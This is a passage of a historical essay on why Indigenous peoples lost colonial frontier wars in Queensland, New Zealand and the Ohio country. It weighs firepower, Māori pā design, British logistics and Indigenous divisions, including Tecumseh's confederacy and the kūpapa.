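Historians disagree widely about the number of deaths. In 1976 Henry Reynolds and Noel Loos estimated that Aboriginal people had killed about 1,000 settlers in Queensland. They assumed that ten Aboriginal people had died for every settler, which gave 10,000 Aboriginal deaths.

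Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, instead used data on police camps and patrols, surviving reports of clashes, and some body counts. According to Pagels, their main step was to estimate that the Native Police carried out 3,420 dispersals between 1859 and 1897, with an average of 12 deaths in each, which gives 41,040 deaths. Triple A gives their total for all frontier killings of Aboriginal people in Queensland, including those by settlers, as 65,180.

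Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards reject this method. According to the Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Speculating about genocide*, they object that the new studies contain errors in counting and calculation and underestimate selection bias. If officers were more likely to record numbers after large killings, the average from those reports would be too high for all dispersals. But officers also had good reason not to write down how many people they had shot. Finnane and Richards question the size of the estimates, and nobody in this dispute doubts that the killing was extensive.

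Pagels tried to avoid the problem by starting from the Snider rifle. If each of 110 troopers hit one person a year for twenty years, they would have shot 2,200 people, an estimate Pagels calls highly conservative. For a higher estimate, Pagels assumes one dispersal per trooper per year and borrows the figure of 12 deaths per dispersal, which gives 12 × 110 × 20, or 26,400 deaths.

The higher number does not independently support Evans and Ørsted-Jensen, because it depends on their disputed average. It also requires 110 separate dispersals a year, although troopers rode in groups, and Evans and Ørsted-Jensen's own figures imply only 90. Pagels reports that the government bought at least 97,000 Snider cartridges in those years, so 26,400 hits would mean more than one cartridge in four struck someone. That seems too high for a force that also hunted and practised with its guns, unless it used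 far more cartridges than the government is known to have bought. The lower figure is very cautious, though, and leaves out everyone the police killed with other weapons or before 1871.

Historians led by Lyndall Ryan have counted frontier deaths across Australia, but only those in massacres. The University of Newcastle's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022) puts the toll at more than 10,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in over 400 massacres, compared with 168 non-Aboriginal people in 13 massacres. The researchers found that the attacks intensified over the decades.

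Better guns may be part of the reason. Clements's estimate and his publisher's figure for British deaths imply that colonists in Tasmania killed roughly three Aboriginal people for every colonist who died in the musket period. Evans and Ørsted-Jensen's totals for Queensland imply a ratio of more than forty to one. But that ratio is only as reliable as their estimate, and it covers decades before the Snider arrived. Connor also thinks the frontier became more violent after 1838, when the army left the fighting to settlers and police. If so, the change began more than thirty years before the Native Police had breech-loaders.

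### The design of the modern pā

In New Zealand both sides had guns. Māori had been buying muskets from European traders since the early nineteenth century. Before the British army arrived, they had fought one another with muskets on a large scale and had adapted their forts to musket fire. The British had a clear advantage only in artillery, and the modern pā greatly reduced it.

A typical pā of the 1840s had two wooden fences. The outer fence was light, and the builders often hung it with flax, which made it harder for attacking gunners to see the damage and tell whether they had opened a gap. The inner fence was heavy timber. Defenders fired from a trench behind it, through openings near the ground. The trench had bends and earth partitions to limit the effect of a shell and to let defenders fire along the face of the fence as well as outwards.

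During a bombardment most of the garrison sheltered in rua, underground bunkers with roofs of timber and earth. When the guns stopped so that the infantry could attack, the defenders returned to the trench. The attackers had to cross open ground and then break through the fence, under fire at very short range from people they could hardly see.

Māori usually built these forts away from their villages and left a way out at the back. If they abandoned one, they lost the labour of building it but few lives, and they could dig another elsewhere. The British might meanwhile have spent weeks hauling heavy guns to the old one.

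The numbers below are approximate, especially those for Māori, whose losses the British often exaggerated.

| Battle | British and colonial force | Māori defenders | British losses | Defenders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ōhaeawai, June–July 1845 | 600, plus Māori allies | 100 | 40 dead, 70 wounded | Perhaps 10 dead |
| Ruapekapeka, December 1845–January 1846 | 1,300, plus 400 Māori allies | 500 | 12 dead, 30 wounded | Perhaps 20 dead |
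| Gate Pā, April 1864 | 1,700 | 230 | 31 dead, 80 wounded | About 25 dead |
| Te Ranga, June 1864 | 600 | 500 | 13 dead, 39 wounded | More than 100 dead |

### Four battles

At Ōhaeawai, in the far north, Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Despard bombarded Kawiti's pā for about a week. His guns were too light to do much harm, so he had a heavier one brought up from a warship. He then ordered an assault on 1 July, although the fence was still standing. The attackers could not get through it, and the defenders shot them down from the trench. The assault lasted only a few minutes. Kawiti's people slipped away about ten days later, and Despard occupied the empty fort.

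At Ruapekapeka the British brought much heavier guns and breached the fence after two weeks. On a Sunday morning a party of Māori allies and soldiers found the pā almost empty and went in. Kawiti and a few others were still inside, but most of the defenders were in the bush behind the pā. According to the traditional story, they had gone out to pray. Belich suggests they meant to draw the British into an ambush among the trees. Either way, most of them escaped, and the fort that the British had spent weeks cutting a road to reach was no longer useful to anyone.

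Gate Pā, near Tauranga, was smaller and had a much flimsier fence. General Duncan Cameron shelled it for most of a day with artillery that included a 110-pounder Armstrong gun, one of the heaviest rifled cannon of the time. About 300 men then stormed the breach. Many got inside, where they were caught in a maze of trenches with defenders firing from cover all around. The attackers lost most of their officers and fled. The garrison left during the night.

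At Te Ranga less than two months later, Colonel Henry Greer surprised a Māori force that was still digging. The trenches were shallow, and the defenders had neither bunkers nor a proper fence. Greer sent for reinforcements, kept firing on the position until they arrived, and then ordered a bayonet charge. Rāwiri Puhirake, who had led the defence of Gate Pā, was among those killed.

These last two battles are unusually comparable because they took place within a few kilometres of each other and involved some of the same people. The British lost at Gate Pā, where they had seven men to every defender, and won at Te Ranga, where they only slightly outnumbered the defenders. The biggest difference was that Māori had finished their fort at Gate Pā but not at Te Ranga. One pair of battles can't prove that this decided the outcomes, and Greer also benefited from surprise. But the two results are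 hard to explain by guns or the number of men alone.

### The quarrel over the pā

In *The Oxford History of New Zealand* (1981), Ann Parsonson wrote that Māori had "no ultimate answer" to grenades, rifles, Armstrong guns, redoubts (small earth forts) and saps (trenches that attackers dig towards a position so that they can approach under cover). Belich quoted the line in 1986 and rejected it, because he thought the modern pā was such an answer. Sinclair replied in his review of Belich's book, "Surely she was correct."

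Parsonson had the better argument about the wars, although Belich was right about the battles. Much of their disagreement depends on the word "ultimate". Gate Pā was an effective defence against Armstrong guns for one afternoon, and a garrison could leave when the British dug a sap toward its pā. But a string of redoubts allowed the British to stay on the land they had taken, and building another pā a few miles away didn't remove them.

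Sinclair also defended his claim that Māori had no comprehensive or coordinated strategy. They did not, for instance, coordinate attacks on the settlements, and Titokowaru and another leader, Te Kooti, fought separate campaigns at the same time. This lack of coordination might have mattered even if every pā had been impregnable.

Saps were slow, but some participants thought they worked. In *The First Taranaki War*, Hill (2013) cites the British officer Robert Carey, who believed that General Thomas Pratt's saps had probably ended the fighting in Taranaki in 1861. Hill finds this claim convincing but disagrees with Carey's reasons for it. At Ōrākau in 1864 the British again dug towards the defences and threw grenades into them.

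Later critics have mostly attacked Belich's claims about originality. In his 1998 television series he argued that Māori had invented trench warfare and linked their forts to the trenches of the First World War. In *Wrighting it*, a review of Matthew Wright's history of the wars, Hilliard thinks the critics had a point. European armies had dug siege trenches for centuries. Sinclair noted that James Cowan had already stressed the importance of the bunkers in the 1920s.

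Wright also disputes who won at Ōhaeawai. Belich emphasises that Kawiti left of his own accord, but Wright argues that Despard learned from the failed assault and drove Kawiti out by bombardment. Wright's evidence includes a speech by Kawiti that Cowan recorded decades later, and Hilliard would not want to rely on it. Hill complains more generally that Belich's version has become almost official even though critics have shown that it is wrong on some key issues.

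Whether the fort design was original has little bearing on why Māori lost. A design copied entirely from a French engineering manual would have protected them just as well. Wright's point about Ōhaeawai is more relevant, because it concerns whether guns could force a garrison out. They probably could, given enough time and a heavy enough bombardment, but they did not destroy the garrison at either Ōhaeawai or Ruapekapeka.

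### What firepower explains

Better rifles can explain only part of the settlers' success in Australia, because by 1870 settlers had already taken Tasmania and most of the south-east, mainly with muzzle-loaders. In those places guns mattered most when combined with surprise or horses, and when the fear of being shot kept Aboriginal people away from their hunting grounds. The case for the Snider rifle is stronger in northern and western Queensland, where small police detachments broke resistance over huge areas. Even there, the police had to find people before they could shoot them, which depended on the troopers' skill in tracking.

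In New Zealand, British firepower shaped how Māori had to fight more than it decided who won. Rifles and artillery made it very dangerous for Māori to meet a large British force in the open, as they found at Te Ranga. They could offset that advantage by digging in, if they had time and the British came to them. But a pā protected only the people inside it, and British troops could go around it to reach the villages and crops beyond.

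## The case for supply: who could keep an army in the field

In his doctoral thesis, which he wrote while working for the New Zealand Army, Taylor argues that the British won the New Zealand Wars above all through logistics, which means moving, feeding and arming a force and treating its sick and wounded so that it can keep fighting. He sees one manoeuvre in February 1864 as the high point of the strategy that won the wars. British troops marched at night past the strongest line of Māori forts in the Waikato, and at dawn they seized the village that fed its garrison. The garrison had left by the next morning.

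Taylor accepts that the British had more men and better equipment for most of the wars. But small, badly equipped forces have sometimes beaten larger ones, so he doesn't think Belich's "overwhelming numbers" alone can explain the result. He thinks good supply organisation mattered more, along with a strategy that exploited Britain's ability to fight for a long time.

### Farmers who fought

The men who fought for the Kīngitanga also grew its food. If they stayed at the front through planting or harvest, their families had less to eat the following year. The Waikato tribes and their allies tried to avoid this by rotating war parties between the forts and their farms. Taylor thinks the rotation probably caused as many problems as it solved. It kept the farms going, but only part of the army could be at the front at any time, and the tribes had to find the labour to build three large forts in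 quick succession.

The Commissariat, the British army's supply department, bought and delivered the soldiers' food, so they didn't have to grow it and could stay in the field all year. When the army lost men in a defeat, harvests in Britain didn't suffer.

Even a successful defence could leave Māori short of food. When Kawiti's people slipped out of Ōhaeawai in July 1845, they left behind what Major Cyprian Bridge judged to be six months' supply of potatoes and maize. The garrison had lost very few people, but it was now midwinter and the food was gone. Taylor notes that other historians had used Bridge's diary for its description of the fort but ignored what he wrote about the potatoes.

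Some British officers noticed this weakness early. William Power, who had worked in army supply in New Zealand, proposed in 1849 that troops attack an enemy chief just before his potatoes ripened, for two or three seasons running. Taylor calls this counter-logistics, which means attacking the enemy's food, stores and transport instead of its fighters. The army couldn't do it in the 1840s because it had too little transport.

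### The road and the river

Governor Grey and General Cameron began preparing to invade the Waikato well over a year before they did so. From the end of 1861 soldiers built the Great South Road from Auckland towards the Mangatāwhiri Stream, the northern boundary of Kīngitanga territory, at a cost of £40,000. They also built fortified camps along the road. The most important, Queen's Redoubt, was about 60 kilometres from Auckland.

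Cameron also needed carts and animals, so the Commissariat set up its own Transport Corps in 1861. In April 1862 the corps moved 2,400 tons of stores 17 kilometres for £3,960, when civilian carriers would have charged £7,200. The War Office in London was not convinced that the corps saved money, and objected that its accounts left out the men's wages.

The army crossed the Mangatāwhiri on 12 July 1863. Five days later a Māori war party attacked a supply convoy on the road behind it, and for almost three months small parties raided convoys, farms and depots south of Auckland. In September between 100 and 200 Māori destroyed the depot at Camerontown, near the mouth of the Waikato River. They burned so many tarpaulins that the army lost stores to the rain for months afterwards.

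This was counter-logistics too, and it worked. Cameron told London at the end of July that he couldn't advance without reinforcements, because guarding the road took so many of his men.

At the end of September the raids almost stopped, and Māori concentrated on holding their forts. Taylor calls the change a watershed but cannot say for certain why it happened. Armoured steamers had begun to arrive on the river, and new militia were about to take over guarding the road. One Māori veteran later said his leaders had told their fighters that wars were not won by killing stragglers. Gustavus von Tempsky, who fought on the colonial side, never understood why Māori had not kept up the raids.

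By mid-October the Transport Corps had stored two months' supplies at Queen's Redoubt, and Cameron was ready to advance. He used the steamers to land troops upriver of the fort at Meremere, and its defenders left. At Rangiriri on 20 November, about 500 Māori faced some 1,400 British troops and repelled repeated assaults. The next morning a white flag went up over the fort. Many defenders apparently expected to negotiate, but the British walked in and took about 180 prisoners.

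*The New Zealand Wars, 1845–1872* (2021) counts Rangiriri among the wars' pivotal battles. Taylor complains that historians have argued about the surrender but neglected the economic and military damage. Each prisoner was a fighter the Kīngitanga could not replace, and probably a farmer too. In December the British occupied Ngāruawāhia, the King's capital, without a fight.

### A supply line in summer

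Cameron now had 12,000 men in the field, up from 3,000 in July, and his forward base was more than 100 kilometres from Auckland. The Waikato was fertile, but the troops found little to eat until they reached the main Māori farms. Nearly all their supplies had to come from the rear, by the route Taylor sets out for March 1864.

| Stage | Distance | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland to Drury | 66 km | Carts, then hired boats and a steamer |
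| Drury to the Mangatāwhiri Stream | 24 km | Army carts |
| Mangatāwhiri to Rangiriri | 32 km | Army boats, packhorses and bullock drays |
| Rangiriri to Ngāruawāhia | 56 km | Army boats, Māori canoes and steamers |
| Ngāruawāhia to Te Rore | 55–64 km | Small steamers |
| Te Rore to Te Awamutu | 24 km | Packhorses and bullock drays |

Men handled some stores sixteen times between Auckland and Ngāruawāhia alone. So much rum disappeared that by December the navy refused to take responsibility for the cargoes it carried. Fodder was the hardest thing to supply, because carting it to the front took more horses and bullocks, which also needed fodder. The Transport Corps had 228 horses when the invasion began and 926 five months later.

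The river also fell so low that by late November the larger steamer, *Pioneer*, could no longer come downstream past Rangiriri. Smaller boats and packhorses had to bring stores that far before it could carry them on. In response, Cameron built depots at short intervals along the river, each with a reserve of food, and opened two other supply routes, one from the Firth of Thames to the east and one from Raglan on the west coast.

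He soon needed the reserves. At the end of January his army moved to Te Rore, close to the Pāterangi forts, and relied on the steamer *Avon* for most of its food. The *Avon* could carry at most about 25 tons and took nearly a day to make the round trip from Ngāruawāhia. On 8 February it hit a snag and sank with ten days' supplies. A replacement steamer, the *Koheroa*, ran aground on its way. The troops lived on what carts and Māori canoes could bring from the nearest depots until the *Koheroa* arrived on 14 February with food for five days. Both Cameron and the naval commander, William Wiseman, said afterwards that a few more days' delay would have forced the army to retreat.

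Taylor tells this story as proof of good planning, and the depots did save the army. But the wealthiest empire in the world had spent two years preparing this campaign, and one submerged log still nearly forced the army to turn back.

### Rangiaowhia and Ōrākau

Pāterangi was a group of four forts that protected one another, with about 2,000 defenders. Packhorses brought their food from Rangiaowhia, a large farming village behind the forts. Cameron saw that an assault might take more lives than the one at Rangiriri, so on the night of 20 February he sent about 1,000 men around the forts. They reached Rangiaowhia at dawn.

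The attack on Rangiaowhia is still notorious. Māori had understood that people who kept away from the forts would be safe, and many families were sheltering in the village. Taylor accepts that the British had made some such commitment. He counts 12 Māori and five soldiers dead, though Māori accounts have long put the toll higher. Some of the Māori died in a burning house. Taylor defends Rangiaowhia as a legitimate target because it fed an army, and compares it to the depot that Māori had destroyed at Camerontown. But unlike Camerontown, which was a military store, Rangiaowhia was full of women, children and old people.

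The next day more than 500 of the Pāterangi defenders began digging in on Hairini Ridge, near the village. Cameron sent 1,200 men with artillery, who drove them off and killed 25. Belich thinks Māori fought there only to cover their retreat. Taylor replies that they could have withdrawn without fighting, and calls Hairini the battle that finally broke Kīngitanga resistance. The loss of the farms is a better explanation for that than the deaths of 25 people, because Rangiaowhia and the nearby village of Kihikihi had 3,000 acres of wheat and vegetables between them, and enough potatoes to feed Cameron's whole force through the winter.

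The last battle in the Waikato came five weeks later at Ōrākau, where about 300 Māori, including women and children, held an earthwork for three days. They had no water and ate their potatoes raw. Hitiri Te Paerata, a survivor, recalled that "we had no bullets, so we fired peach-stones and plugs of wood". The British issued about 40,000 rifle cartridges in one day, more than 130 for every person inside. On the third day the defenders refused a call to surrender, then broke out together. Taylor puts their losses at 160 dead and 50 wounded, many of them during the pursuit.

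Taylor believes that the defenders had already lost for lack of supplies before anyone fired a shot, as Cameron intended. He is probably right about the food. But the seizure of Rangiaowhia cannot explain the lack of water, which resulted from a badly chosen site, and it had little to do with the lack of bullets.

### Chute's march

In Taranaki, on the west coast, troops went further and made crops their main target. From March 1864, small columns from New Plymouth moved from village to village, pulling up potatoes, maize and taro. One settler wrote that destroying an acre of potatoes did more to end the war than killing a Māori.

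According to Taylor, the troops making these raids needed a secure base nearby and short, safe routes back to it. They also had to destroy what they found and leave, because holding land takes far more supplies. He thinks these conditions first existed together in Taranaki in 1864.

The largest of these operations began on 30 December 1865, when Major General Trevor Chute marched north from Whanganui. He soon had more than 700 men, including British regulars, colonial Forest Rangers and kūpapa. In the first half of January they burned villages across south Taranaki and crops that would have fed the villagers through the winter, and they stormed the fort at Otapawa. They killed 68 Māori and lost 14 men.

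Chute then led 480 men inland through the forest east of Mount Taranaki. He expected to cover the 85 kilometres in three days, but the march took nine. The food had run out by the fifth day, and the men killed and ate two of their packhorses before a relief party reached them with biscuits. Taylor thinks the risk was pointless and that Chute was lucky to meet so few enemies.

In six weeks Chute's force took seven forts and destroyed 21 villages. Settlers praised his boldness and thought he had outdone Cameron, whom they considered slow and cautious. Taylor argues that Chute's January raids depended on the depots and redoubts that Cameron had spent the previous year building along the coast.

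### St Clair and Wayne

The United States had learned similar lessons in Ohio seventy years earlier. In 1790 General Josiah Harmar marched against a confederacy of Miami, Shawnee, Lenape and other nations resisting settlement north of the Ohio River. His troops burned hundreds of houses and about 20,000 bushels of corn and other food. According to Spindler, they also lost 73 regulars and 100 militiamen, mostly in ambushes, and the confederacy was raiding settlements again by January. Burning crops alone did not win the war, because Harmar went home and left the confederacy's fighters free to return.

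General Arthur St Clair tried again in 1791 with a larger army. *Selected Papers From The 1983 And 1984 George Rogers Clark Trans-Appalachian Frontier History Conferences* explains that a private contractor had to deliver rations all the way to the troops in the field. The contractor, William Duer, did this badly. The U.S. Army's *St. Clair's Campaign of 1791* says that St Clair set out in September short of rations and tools, with half the 4,000 soldiers he had planned for, and covered one mile on the first day.

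By early November desertion and detachments had reduced his force to about 1,400. He had just sent one of his two regular regiments back along the trail, partly to stop deserters from robbing a supply convoy. At dawn on 4 November about 1,000 warriors under Little Turtle of the Miami and Blue Jacket of the Shawnee attacked his camp. They killed more than 600 soldiers in the worst defeat an Indigenous force ever inflicted on the United States.

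Windisch (2018) argues in *A Thousand Slain* that this disaster persuaded American politicians to accept a standing army, which many had feared as a threat to liberty. Congress paid for a much larger force, and its new commander, Anthony Wayne, spent about two years training it and moving it slowly north. He built a chain of forts, including one on the site of St Clair's defeat.

In June 1794 the confederacy attacked a packhorse convoy outside that fort and captured or killed several hundred animals. Its warriors then assaulted the fort but failed to take it, and many of those from the Great Lakes went home. Wayne met the rest at Fallen Timbers, near present-day Toledo, on 20 August. By most accounts they had expected him for days and had fasted, as was their custom before battle, so many were away looking for food when he arrived. The fighting lasted about an hour and killed only a few dozen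 on each side. Wayne's men then spent days destroying the cornfields along the Maumee River, and a year later the confederacy's leaders signed away most of Ohio.

Wayne could wait until his men were trained and his stores had arrived, and this set him apart from St Clair more than his forts did. St Clair had built forts too. The U.S. Army's account describes Fort Hamilton, which he built about 35 miles into his march, as a supply depot. Wayne also had supply problems, because his contractors failed to stock his posts on time. Little Turtle's forces, as Spindler notes, lacked the supplies for a long war. Britain's refusal to help them after the battle also mattered, but that is a separate explanation.

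### Was supply a cause of its own?

A sceptic could say that good supply is simply a result of a society's size and wealth. Lee, a military historian, gives this objection a theoretical basis by arguing that how an army feeds and moves itself depends on how its society produces food and how densely its people live. Farming states could quarter garrisons in towns and feed them from local markets. On thinly settled frontiers, they had to pay for roads and bring food a long way, which they could afford only because their core provinces were peaceful and paid taxes.

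The war took so many men off the land that the price of flour in Auckland rose from about £14 to £30 a ton. The Commissariat bought two shiploads from Tasmania at £20 a ton. Māori growers who lost a harvest had no outside supplier to buy from and no treasury to pay for imports.

The settlers had the same problem as Māori. By late October 1863 almost every man in Auckland between 15 and 54 was on military duty, including the men who built the army's boats and baked its biscuits. But the government could draw on outsiders to fight while its own people worked. It recruited about 2,500 men to serve in return for confiscated land, and then began sending the Auckland militia home.

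Wealth and a large population did not guarantee good supply, however. The United States had nearly four million people in 1791, but St Clair's army still went hungry. Britain was rich in the 1840s, but its troops in New Zealand struggled to move guns and food a few dozen kilometres. The British army learned much about supply from the Crimean War of the 1850s, when its supply system failed disastrously, and officers in New Zealand had to work out the rest for themselves.

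Taylor's evidence from 1865 is harder to reconcile with his argument. British logistics in south Taranaki were poor that year. Supply officers quarrelled with the army's other departments over who controlled the transport, 13 people drowned when boats capsized in the surf, and soldiers who had gorged on captured pigs still demanded their full rations. By mid-year the advance had stopped. Yet Taylor concedes that these failures did not change the outcome. If the quality of supply had been decisive, they should have done more than delay the British.

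He makes a similar concession in his conclusion, saying that his research generally confirms, with qualifications, the view that Māori defeat was inevitable. That leaves a narrower claim than the one he began with. Logistics explains well why the British won in the Waikato in 1864 after struggling in the north in 1845, and why Wayne succeeded where St Clair had failed. It explains less well why the settlers won in the end, because a society that could lose an army and pay for another had several chances to get its supply right.

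The colony eventually learned to keep an army in the field without Britain. In 1868 its only field force had fallen apart after fighting Titokowaru. By November 1881, according to *The Logistics of 1881*, the government could assemble and feed 1,589 men outside Parihaka, a Taranaki community that was peacefully resisting land confiscation. It had spent more than two years building roads, camps and stores for the purpose. The troops met no armed resistance, arrested the leaders and destroyed houses and crops. The settler population had roughly doubled since 1868, which fits the view that a growing colony can eventually afford its own logistics.

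The evidence on Māori supply is thin. Taylor left it out, except where it affected the British, because he thought it needed a study of its own. So he shows in detail how the British solved their supply problems, but not how close Māori came to solving theirs. What he does mention suggests that Māori planned carefully. Before the invasion they had planted crops near the front to feed their raiding parties. In creeks south of Auckland, colonial volunteers found 18 new canoes, each big enough for 50 or 60 men. In the four months before the *Avon* sank, Māori almost never attacked the boats and convoys that fed Cameron's army.

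## The case for division: Tecumseh's confederacy and Indigenous allies of the settlers

Māori crews carried supplies by canoe for the British army that invaded the Waikato. In all four conflicts some Indigenous people fought or worked on the settlers' side, and many more stayed out of the war. If division explains the defeats, the same peoples with the same guns might have kept much more of their land by fighting together. Tecumseh believed this, and he made the most ambitious attempt at unity.

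### Tenskwatawa's visions

Tecumseh's confederacy began as the religious movement of his brother, Tenskwatawa. R. David Edmunds's *Tenskwatawa*, in the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, describes him as an alcoholic and an unsuccessful healer until the spring of 1805, when he had a series of visions. He said the Master of Life had shown him a paradise, and a hell where unrepentant drinkers burned.

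Tenskwatawa taught that the Master of Life had made the Indians, the British, the French and the Spaniards, but that the Americans were children of the Great Serpent, the evil power in the universe. His followers had to give up alcohol, Christianity and many American goods. If they did, he promised, the game would return to the forests, their dead relatives would live again, and they would get their land back.

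The promise about game mattered because families could no longer live by hunting and trapping. They sold land to survive, which left them with even less game. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Tecumseh* calls this a vicious spiral and reports that Indigenous nations gave up at least 30 million acres between 1803 and 1805.

The message appealed to people from many nations. William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, tried to discredit Tenskwatawa by telling the Lenape to ask him for a miracle, such as making the sun stand still. In June 1806 Tenskwatawa correctly predicted an eclipse. Two years later, traders found most Ojibwe villages on the southern shore of Lake Superior deserted because so many people were travelling to see him.

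The movement also set neighbours against each other. In 1806 Tenskwatawa helped Lenape converts decide which of their own people were witches, and the converts burned four people. When he began a similar purge among the Wyandot, chiefs who favoured the Americans stepped in to save the accused.

In 1808 he moved his followers to Prophetstown, on the Tippecanoe River in Indiana, where there was more game and fewer Americans. He still could not feed everyone who came, and many died during the first winter.

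### Land in common

On 30 September 1809, representatives of the Miami, Lenape and Potawatomi signed the Treaty of Fort Wayne, which transferred more than three million acres in Indiana and Illinois to the United States. Tenskwatawa opposed the treaty but couldn't stop it. Many of his followers then turned to Tecumseh, who offered a political plan.

Tecumseh held that the land belonged to all the nations in common, so nobody could sell any of it without everyone's consent. Several nations often hunted over the same country. Without this rule, Harrison needed only one of them to sell, and a nation that refused might lose the land anyway and see a neighbour collect the payment.

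He explained this to Harrison at Vincennes, the territorial capital, in August 1810. Several versions of his speech survive. In the one from Harrison's records, *Speech at Vincennes*, Tecumseh accused the governor of taking tribes aside and advising them not to unite. He also said that his followers had tried "to destroy village chiefs by whom all mischief is done", because the chiefs sold the land. He had already threatened to kill those who had signed the treaty if the Americans did not return the land.

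The threat gave established leaders good reason to oppose him. His support came mainly from young warriors, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, and older chiefs were more likely to resist, partly because the confederacy undermined their authority at home. Tecumseh told Harrison that he meant to take power from the village chiefs and give it to the warriors. He probably had no gentler way to enforce a ban on land sales, but this approach meant that uniting the nations required a power struggle inside each one.

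### Tippecanoe

Tecumseh spent much of 1810 and 1811 recruiting. Teaching American History's *Address to the Osage* describes his journeys from the Great Lakes to the Gulf of Mexico. In the summer of 1811 he brought about 300 people to Vincennes for more talks. As he left, he told Harrison he was going south to enlist the nations there.

Harrison took advantage of Tecumseh's absence and marched about 1,000 men to Prophetstown. Tenskwatawa had agreed to avoid a fight, but he decided to attack rather than surrender the village. He assured his followers that his medicine would protect them from bullets. About 700 of them attacked the American camp before dawn on 7 November, and withdrew after three hours, short of ammunition. Each side lost 60 to 70 dead. The Americans then burned the village.

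The battle ended Tenskwatawa's religious leadership, but by June 1812 the confederacy was at least as strong as before. That month Tecumseh set out for Fort Malden, a British post across the river from Detroit, to get lead and powder. He didn't yet know that the United States had declared war on Britain.

### Detroit and the Thames

Many warriors stayed out of the war at first, because they remembered Britain's earlier broken promises and thought the odds were poor. Early victories changed their minds. On 5 August Tecumseh and a small party ambushed an American supply train south of Detroit. Eleven days later he and about 600 warriors joined General Brock's advance on Detroit. Brock warned the American commander, William Hull, that he would not be able to control the warriors once fighting began, and Hull surrendered without a battle. Hundreds of people then gave up their neutrality, and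 by autumn Tecumseh had about a thousand warriors with him.

In 1813 the war turned against them. Tecumseh and the British general Henry Procter failed to take Fort Meigs, in Ohio, though they captured 500 men from a force sent to relieve it. Procter did nothing when warriors began killing the prisoners, and the killing ended only when Tecumseh arrived.

In September the Americans won control of Lake Erie, and Procter could no longer get enough provisions for his army and its allies. He began preparing to retreat and did not consult the warriors. Tecumseh begged him to leave them arms so that they could fight on alone, but Procter promised to make a stand further east, on the Thames River. Tecumseh went with him. Some of Tecumseh's followers left along the way, convinced that Procter would never fight. On 5 October the British troops broke at the first American attack. About 500 warriors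 kept fighting against some 3,000 Americans, and Tecumseh died in the battle.

Just over a week later, several of the nations that had fought beside Tecumseh signed a truce. "We do not listen to one another, we do not rise together," the Odawa chief Naywash said in 1814.

The alliance was fragile because neither Tecumseh nor any other leader could order a warrior to fight. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography explains that a nation needed its young men to hunt as well as fight, and couldn't survive losses that a European army could. Each man therefore decided for himself whether a battle was worth the risk. The custom protected small communities, but it meant that support for the confederacy rose and fell with its chances of success.

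### Who refused Tecumseh

Gregory Evans Dowd's *A Spirited Resistance* (1992), the best-known study of these disagreements, distinguishes nativists from accommodationists. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing, nativists used religious ideas to justify resisting the settlers, while accommodationists favoured cooperation but not submission. Dowd concludes that divisions inside communities damaged the struggle and that enmity between tribes had little to do with its failure, according to a description by the bookseller Indian Country Books. He also blames colonial influence over Indigenous government and the sheer force of the American campaign.

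Tecumseh's own nation was divided. Most of the Shawnee in Ohio followed Black Hoof, an older chief who had fought the Americans until Fallen Timbers and then made peace. He wanted ploughs, cattle and a mill for his town of Wapakoneta, and secure title to its land. He seems to have thought that the United States would find it harder to remove peaceful farmers than hunters who followed a militant prophet. By 1808, according to Connexions' *Tecumseh*, he was demanding that Tenskwatawa's followers leave the area.

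Tarhe of the Wyandot kept his people at Sandusky from joining the confederacy, and Little Turtle of the Miami opposed the settlement at Prophetstown. Like Black Hoof, both had fought the United States in the 1790s. They had seen an alliance destroy one American army and then lose to the next, so they had more reason than most to doubt that they could win another war.

Tecumseh's best-known opponent in the south was Pushmataha, one of the main leaders of the Choctaw in what is now Mississippi. Decades later, writers published long speeches that the two men supposedly gave in a debate in 1811, but the wording is unreliable. The argument the writers attribute to Pushmataha is plausible: his people traded with the Americans, had never fought them, and would risk everything by starting now. In 1813 he led Choctaw warriors against Creek allies of Tecumseh.

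The Choctaw fit Dowd's conclusion less well. Nearly all their leaders turned Tecumseh down, and they had fought a long war with the Creek within living memory. Their rivalry with the Creek was probably as important as any quarrel among themselves.

### The Creek civil war

Of the southern nations, the Creek, who lived mostly in present-day Alabama and Georgia, responded most strongly to Tecumseh, and they split over the same questions. After Tecumseh's visit, Creek prophets began preaching a message much like Tenskwatawa's. Their followers became known as Red Sticks, after their red war clubs. The Red Sticks' main opponents controlled the Creek National Council, which worked with the American agent, Benjamin Hawkins.

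In early 1813 a party of Creek warriors returning from the north killed several settlers. Hawkins demanded justice, and the council had the killers executed. Red Sticks then attacked the council's supporters and besieged the town of Tuckabatchee. The Creek were already fighting one another when the United States entered the war. In July, American militia attacked Red Sticks bringing gunpowder from Spanish Florida, and in August the Red Sticks killed about 250 people at Fort Mims, including Creek families who had taken shelter there.

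The decisive battle took place at Horseshoe Bend, in Alabama, on 27 March 1814. General Andrew Jackson led about 3,300 men, including some 500 Cherokee and 100 Creek allies, against about 1,000 Red Sticks behind a log wall across a bend in the river. Cherokee warriors swam the river, took the Red Sticks' canoes and used them to attack from behind. More than 800 Red Sticks died.

That August, Jackson made the Creek sign away more than 20 million acres. Nearly all the chiefs who signed had been on his side, and much of the land was theirs.

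### Kūpapa

Soutar's *Ngati Porou Leadership* (2000) argues that Ngāti Porou, the people of the East Cape, allied with the British Crown to protect and advance the tribe's own interests. Soutar rejects, in their case, the explanation in older histories that the kūpapa acted mainly out of loyalty to the Crown. He belongs to the tribe and acknowledges that this may bias him, but he also had access to family manuscripts that earlier historians had not used.

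In 1865 Ngāti Porou fought a civil war. Some of them had joined Pai Mārire, a new religion whose followers opposed land sales, and Rāpata Wahawaha became the leading commander against them. By defeating the converts, he and his allies gave the government less excuse to send an army and confiscate the tribe's land. Wahawaha later fought for the government well beyond his own district. In the late twentieth century some newspaper writers called him a traitor to the Māori cause, but Soutar thinks this criticism comes from a superficial understanding of the tribe's aims.

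Te Arawa, who live around Rotorua, had old enemies in the Waikato and at Tauranga. In April 1864 Te Arawa blocked a large force from the East Coast that wanted to cross their land to help the Kīngitanga. Letting it through would have strengthened those enemies, and the government was offering Te Arawa arms and pay.

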